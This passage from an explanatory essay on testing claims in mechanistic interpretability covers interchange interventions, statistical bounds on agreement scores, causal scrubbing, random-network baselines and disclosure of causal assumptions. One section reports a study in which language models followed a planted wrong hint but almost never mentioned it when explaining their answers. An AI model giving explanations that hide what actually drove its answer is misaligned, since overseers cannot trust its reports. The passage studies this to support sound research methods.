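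Distributed alignment search raises the same issue. Training selects a map that makes the predictions come true, so what counts as changing a variable depends partly on whether the predictions come true, much as it did for Sofia. The search isn't fully circular, because it allows only certain maps and researchers can keep the learned map fixed when they test new inputs. With fewer restrictions on the map, the search comes closer to Sofia's rule.

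### Whether shared predictions explain the mechanism

If we accept the defender's reading of the equality circuit, both descriptions predict the output for every combination of D1 and D2. That is enough for someone who only wants to control the output by overwriting those bits.

The standard algorithm isn't enough for someone who wants to know how the circuit works. It computes E2 from the second pair alone, but no unit in the circuit does this. The circuit computes D2 from all four inputs, then gets E2 by comparing D2 with D1. If we cut the connections from the first pair to D2, E2 will often be wrong, even though the second pair and its connections are unchanged. We could expect this from the circuit's own description, but not from the standard algorithm.

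The two descriptions therefore fit equally well only if the experimenter changes activations and not connections. Predictions about activations may be enough for steering a network. But removing a component, retraining part of the network or finding where a comparison takes place also requires knowing which parts compute which quantities. Models can differ on this even when they predict the same effects for every change to the activations.

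## Tests that could refute a claim of implementation

Sofia could always rescue her theory because she decided after each experiment what counted as an intervention. A claim that a network implements an algorithm involves several such decisions, and anyone who leaves one until after the test can use it to rescue the claim. The table lists the decisions to make before the test, using the claim that Alpaca checks a price against a lower bound as an example.

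| What to fix | Example | What a late choice would allow |
|---|---|---|
| High-level model | One true-or-false variable for the lower-bound check, which feeds the answer | Switching to whichever algorithm fits best |
| Map | One stored rotation of layer 10 and the coordinates that carry the variable | Replacing a map that failed |
| Family of maps | Rotations only | Trying non-linear maps once the rotations have failed |
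| Inputs | Prices from $0.00 to $9.99, with bounds that the search did not use | Leaving out the questions on which the claim fails |
| Interventions | Swaps between randomly chosen pairs of questions | Choosing pairs for which the algorithm predicts no change |
| Error measure | 1 if the answer differs from the prediction, 0 if not | Giving no weight to the errors that occurred |
| Threshold | At least 80% of swaps succeed, where a useless map would score 50% | Setting it just below the observed score |

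### What a score of 97% establishes

Suppose a researcher has fixed all this, and a network agrees with its high-level model in 970 of 1,000 randomly chosen swaps. The true rate of agreement, over all the swaps that could have come up, may be lower than 97%, because the sample may have been lucky. Hoeffding's inequality limits the role of luck. For *n* independent tests with scores between 0 and 1, the average score exceeds the true rate by ε or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this probability to 5% gives

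$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.039$$

The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 93.1%.

By the same calculation, a score below 91.1% would refute the claim that the true rate is at least 95%, and a score above 98.9% would confirm it, but a score of 97% would do neither. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it holds for any kind of score between 0 and 1. If each swap either succeeds or fails, an exact binomial calculation for the same 97% score gives a lower bound of about 96%, which would confirm the claim. Because the method of calculation can change the result, the researcher should also choose it in advance.

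The tests also have to be independent. A thousand sentences yield a million ordered pairs, but each sentence appears in about 2,000 of them, so the pairs contain much less information than a million independent tests would.

The calculation further assumes that the researcher chose the map without looking at these 1,000 swaps. Suppose instead that she tried 1,000 maps on them and reported the best. If every map had a true rate of 90% and their luck was independent, the best would typically score about 93%. The usual correction, named after Bonferroni, allows each map only a thousandth of the 5% risk, so that the total risk stays at 5%:

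$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1000/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.070$$

The lower bound falls to about 90.0%.

Fresh test data removes this penalty. If the researcher picks the best map on one set of swaps and then tests only that map on 1,000 new swaps, the second test involves one map instead of a thousand, so a score of 97% again gives a bound of 93.1%. The map may well score lower the second time, because part of its first score was luck. Fresh data is especially important for distributed alignment search, which chooses among infinitely many rotations, so there is no finite number of maps to correct for. The new data is no longer fresh once anyone uses the result to revise the map.

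### Certified interventional fidelity

Many researchers check their results while a test is still running and stop when the results look good. This invalidates the calculation above, because someone who checks after every swap has many chances to stop on a lucky streak. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides bounds that allow for it. The method starts by stating which quantity the test estimates:

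$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(x,i)\sim D\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(x,i)\,]$$

Here *D* is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and *Y* is a score between 0 and 1. If *Y* is 1 when the network agrees with the high-level model and 0 otherwise, θ is the true IIA. The formula also covers circuit tests, where *Y* is the share of a behavior that the circuit restores.

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each number of tests, that are all correct at once with probability 95%, so the experimenter can stop testing whenever she likes. One way to construct it is to divide the 5% risk among all possible stopping points, giving the *n*th a share of $6/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These shares add up to 1. With 970 successes in 1,000 swaps, the lower bound on the success rate is then only 87.5%.

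A method based on betting can need fewer swaps. For each possible value of the true rate, a hypothetical gambler bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. The experimenter can therefore reject any value for which the gambler's stake has grown 20-fold. This happens quickly when nearly every swap has the same outcome. In Asiaee's version, if every swap succeeds, the stake against a true rate of 90% grows by at most 5% per swap, and 64 swaps are enough to reject that rate.

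Asiaee tried this on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Each high-level model was a smaller network that kept or combined some of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, every unit of the smaller network had a fixed chance of taking its value from another image, with a matching change in the original network. The scores for models with 256 units depended heavily on that chance:

| How the model was simplified | Agreement with a 10% chance of swapping each unit | Agreement with a 50% chance |
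|---|---|---|
| Drop the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units by learned formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Drop units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At a swap rate of 10%, the betting method certified agreement above 90% for the best of these models after 64 tests, the smallest number possible, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,141. At a swap rate of 50%, none of the models came near 90% agreement. The two results are compatible because they apply to different sets of interventions, so a claim of agreement is meaningless without the swap rate.

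In a second experiment, on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads restored between 95.9% and 97.2% of the model's preference for the right name. The betting method certified that every circuit restored at least 90%, after 102 to 118 tests. Several circuits can therefore pass, including some that leave out most of the heads in the others, so certification isn't grounds for choosing one explanation over another.

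Asiaee also lets the experimenter focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, without changing the quantity being estimated. The experimenter draws a fraction α of the tests from a distribution she chooses and the rest from Π, then weights each result to correct for how often she oversampled that intervention. Suppose 1% of interventions in Π cause failures, and she devotes 30% of her tests to those. About 31% of all tests then fail, but each failure has a weight of only 0.033, so the estimated failure rate is still 1%.

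In Asiaee's experiments, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed more tests than ordinary sampling. To show that one model's agreement was below 70%, it needed a median of 118 tests, compared with 88 for ordinary sampling. To show that another model's agreement was above 90%, it needed a median of 3,800, compared with 1,217. In the first case, about 45% of tests showed disagreement, so ordinary sampling found failures easily. The adaptive sampler might do better when failures are rare, such as those caused by a trigger phrase.

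Asiaee states that the bounds concern only estimation. If we applied them to the sixteen-state lookup table, we would soon certify an IIA close to 1 for an algorithm that the network does not follow.

### Causal scrubbing

In certification, the experimenter chooses the interventions, whereas causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, derives them from the hypothesis. It replaces activations only in ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right, then checks whether the network still performs as well.

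Causal scrubbing can test the claim that a network stores the sum of two numbers in a group of units before adding a third. On the input 1, 3 and 5, it would replace the group's activations with those from a run on 2, 2 and 9, where the first two numbers have the same sum. The claim predicts that the output will still be 9, but the output would probably change if the group also carried the third number. Interchange interventions also use source inputs whose first two numbers have a different sum. Causal scrubbing takes the activations that the hypothesis calls irrelevant from a randomly chosen input. It works backward through the network and treats every path from input to output separately, so a single run can mix activations from many inputs.

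In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Erik Jenner and co-authors compare causal scrubbing with interchange interventions. Each method accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

The small XOR network with hidden units U, V and W gives an example that interchange interventions can accept. Its output is 1 if U + V + W is at least 2. The claim that U carries OR, W carries NAND and V doesn't matter has an IIA of 1 if the experimenter swaps one unit at a time, although V carries OR too. Scrubbing replaces all three units at once. It takes U from an input with the same value of OR, W from an input with the same value of NAND, and V from any input. When both inputs are 0, U stays 0, but V and W can now both be 1, and this happens a quarter of the time. The network then wrongly outputs 1. Over all four inputs, accuracy falls from 100% to about 85%, so causal scrubbing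 rejects the claim. (Interchange interventions on several units at once can reject it too, and Jenner and colleagues consider simultaneous interventions necessary for any method of this kind.)

The verdict also depends on what the experimenter measures. Causal scrubbing compares averages over all inputs, usually the average loss, which measures the network's errors. If the experimenter compared average outputs instead, the XOR network's average would change only from 0.50 to 0.48, because wrong 1s and wrong 0s nearly cancel. Interchange interventions are stricter in this respect because they check each output against the prediction for that output.

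Conversely, causal scrubbing accepts an almost uninformative explanation. Suppose the high-level model has one variable for every part of the network, and each variable stores a copy of everything that feeds into it. Scrubbing may only replace an activation with one from an input that has the same high-level value. Here every value contains the whole input, so scrubbing can't change anything and performance stays the same. Interchange interventions reject this explanation because its final variable is a copy of the input instead of an answer. A commenter on the comparison replied that the same-value restriction is not fundamental to causal scrubbing, so an extended version might reject the explanation too.

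Both methods check only the output, so they may accept a high-level model with invented steps that never affect the output. Another method in the comparison, locally consistent abstraction, checks each step against the next one and would detect the invented steps. But if a network averages two identical copies of a mechanism, this method often accepts an explanation that mentions only one of them. Jenner is not sure that the strictest test is always best, because a stricter test may require a larger explanation, and nobody knows how much the extra strictness helps predict behavior on new kinds of input.

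### Baselines from networks with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis, regions of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, which is the same error as trying 1,000 maps and reporting only the best. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the error in a BERT model with random weights. Several directions in the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

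A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. For these the paper recommends running the whole analysis again on a system that can't contain the claimed mechanism. Each kind of baseline answers a different question:

| Baseline | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same architecture with random weights | The method finds the mechanism whether or not the network has learned it |
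| One block of layers with random weights | What that block learned is not needed for the result |
| Shuffled labels | The method can fit arbitrary labels |
| A partly trained version | The result does not depend on the later part of training |

The test need not take much computation, because 20 random networks can be enough. If training made no difference, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the trained network would outscore all 20 random ones less than 5% of the time.

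A random-network baseline would have revealed the problem with the eight-layer reversible maps that gave untrained Pythia models a perfect IIA. It is less useful for detecting parasite features, which connect a real gender direction to a real verb direction in a trained network. Scoring higher than a random network shows that training affects the score, but not that the network learned the claimed algorithm.

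### Removing only the variable under test

A more specific baseline keeps the trained network but removes the variable's identity. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) uses such baselines to test whether a language model's explanation of an answer depends on what caused the answer. Each prompt contains a multiple-choice question and a hint saying that an expert chose a particular option, which is always wrong. In the three main models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, two of the three mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. But the hint might still influence an explanation that doesn't mention it, so Eftekharizadeh looked at the activations.

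One test of whether a model's explanation uses a hint copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the next-word prediction by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run with a different hint shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the hint named. The first result is therefore little evidence that the explanation uses the hint.

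Another test fitted a direction that predicts which option the hint named, then removed that direction from the activations. Eftekharizadeh set the conditions for a pass before looking at the test data:

- The effect must be distinguishable from zero.
- A baseline direction must reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval.
- The baseline's own effect must be close to zero. Its whole 95% confidence interval must lie between −10% and +10% of the effect of actually changing the hint.

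In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction predicted the hint very well, and removing it had a clearer effect than removing random directions with similar geometry. But removing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. With only the random directions for comparison, the effect would have seemed specific to the hint.

A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, met all three conditions when the experimenter replaced the direction's value instead of removing it. Eftekharizadeh reports this as a pass but points out that the edits along the hint direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one. This difference in edit size could explain the difference in effect. The effect was also only about 0.05% as large as the effect of changing the hint itself. The conditions set no minimum effect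 size, so a pass shows at most that an effect is specific, not that it is important.

The same model also shows the value of testing on fresh data. Removing the direction had an effect clearly above zero on the questions used to choose the design, but on the test questions the effect was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

### Whether a failed test refutes the model or the map

For Eftekharizadeh, a failed test shows only that the claim is "not established", because the explanation might use the hint by a route that the tests didn't examine. Niall Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* raises the same issue. It reports a failed search for a carry variable in four-digit addition by Olmo-3-7B, a language model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Probes predicted the carry from the model's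 activations at the end of the prompt with about 71–74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

Dalton used Boundless DAS to learn maps on 1,024 pairs of problems, chose among the candidate maps using 256 other pairs, and tested the chosen map on 64 new pairs. Swapping the learned coordinates succeeded in only 1 of 64 cases (1.6%) for an early version of the model and 8 of 64 (12.5%) for the final version, although those coordinates made up about half of the layer. Copying whole activations over eight tokens never produced the predicted answer on another 64 problems.

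The result refutes the claims about these two maps. Even for the better one, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true success rate below 28% with 95% confidence. The result does not refute the high-level model, because the claim that the network uses a carry requires only that some suitable map exist. Refuting that claim would require showing that every map in the permitted family fails, and a search can show this only if it is guaranteed to find a suitable map when one exists. Dalton searched four layers and two positions, and lists other possible explanations for the result, including a carry spread over several tokens or layers, a non-linear encoding, poor optimization, and an incorrect assumption that the network uses carries at all.

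The model's written reasoning makes one of these explanations more plausible. When Dalton stopped the final version from attending to a written step that used a carry, its answers changed little more often than when he blocked a random step. Blocking the step before it as well changed them significantly more often than blocking two random steps. The model may therefore be able to recover a carry from elsewhere in the text, in which case changing it in one place wouldn't be enough. (This is tentative, because blocking both steps also disrupted other digits.)

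Failing to find a carry in Olmo would be stronger evidence against the high-level model if the same search had found one in a network known to contain it. For example, one could train a network of similar size to store a carry in a known place, perhaps in a rotated form, and check that the search finds it. A flaw in the search would then be a less likely explanation for the failure in Olmo. Even so, the failure would be evidence only against carries that the search could have detected.

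### Requiring a mechanism to hold across languages

A map can also pass because of some accidental feature of the test inputs, such as their language. Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes accepting a mechanism only if it works in the same way when the meaning stays fixed and the language changes. In the main example, a model translates sentences into French and has to choose the grammatical gender of words that refer to a person. The source sentence may be in English, German or Spanish. The proposed circuit must pass four kinds of test:

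| Intervention | Required result |
|---|---|
| Disable the circuit | The model's preference for the right form drops by at least a set amount |
| Copy the circuit's activations from a sentence that requires a different gender | The preference shifts in the predicted direction by at least a set amount |
| Copy them from a sentence with the same meaning in another language | The preference hardly changes |
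| Copy activations that identify only the language | The preference hardly changes |

The score *T* is the probability that a randomly chosen intervention gives the required result. The mechanism passes if *T* reaches a threshold η overall and for each language *e* separately:

$$\min_e T(e) \ge \eta$$

Taking the minimum across languages prevents good results in English from hiding failures in German. The circuit can consist of different units in different languages, because Long allows a learned map to translate activations from one language to another.

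The threshold η has to be fairly high because a circuit with no effect passes the last two tests, and so scores 50% if all four are equally common. Long proposes running the whole procedure on random circuits and on circuits that only track the language, then setting η so that few of them pass. The learned map that translates between languages could also produce the agreement itself if it is flexible enough, as alignment maps can. Long requires researchers to fit the map on separate data, which helps but may not be enough if the map learns to solve the task.

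Long proposes experiments but reports no results. The experiments depend on sentences that have the same meaning. Changing "he" to "she", for example, changes what the French sentence requires, so the two versions can't count as the same sentence in different forms. A failure would refute only the claim that the mechanism is independent of language, because a model might have a real mechanism for English that it doesn't use for German.

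Related experiments suggest that the requirement may be possible to meet. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) took structures that control grammar in one language and tested them on others. Across fifteen languages and four models, it found that the models reuse shared mechanisms. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) found 22 features that recurred in all four of its translation settings in each of two Gemma models. It tests separately whether a feature that starts a translation still has its effect when the languages change, rather than treating recurrence as proof of a causal role.

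### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

None of these tests can refute an assumption that researchers never state. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability papers often report a good score as though it established a cause. For instance, a high IIA supports a claim about a mechanism only if the search found a genuine correspondence rather than an accidental one, and IIA doesn't test this.

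Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The other four did not state them. Lin and Liu found no test in any of the papers that could have refuted its causal claim, though three papers partly examined how sensitive their conclusions were. Five papers used a validation score as causal support without distinguishing validation from causal support, and another three did so in part.

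Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers independently. The coders again found no section dedicated to assumptions, and they judged that between 19 and 26 papers substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how one resolved their disagreements. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic information about each paper, so they could not have known whether the main text had a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with an agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

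Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if it is, to name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They answer three objections:

- Interpretability is engineering and not causal science. They reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language.
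- Formal disclosure is premature. They reply that they don't require any particular theory of causation, only the assumptions that the authors' own interventions already need.
- Authors will fill the section with standard phrases. They reply that reviewers should learn to tell real assumptions and tests from empty ones.

The last objection seems the most serious, because a list of assumptions is easy to write and a reviewer can't easily tell whether it is complete. A useful entry would name an observation that could count against the authors' claim. For example, the claim about Alpaca assumes that the learned rotation does not itself solve the price task. This assumption would be in doubt if a rotation learned on an untrained network worked just as well on new versions of the question. Wu and colleagues ran this comparison, and the untrained network's score fell to zero. Lin and Liu still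 list Wu and colleagues' paper as having no test that could refute its claim, perhaps because the paper never presented the comparison as a test of a stated assumption.
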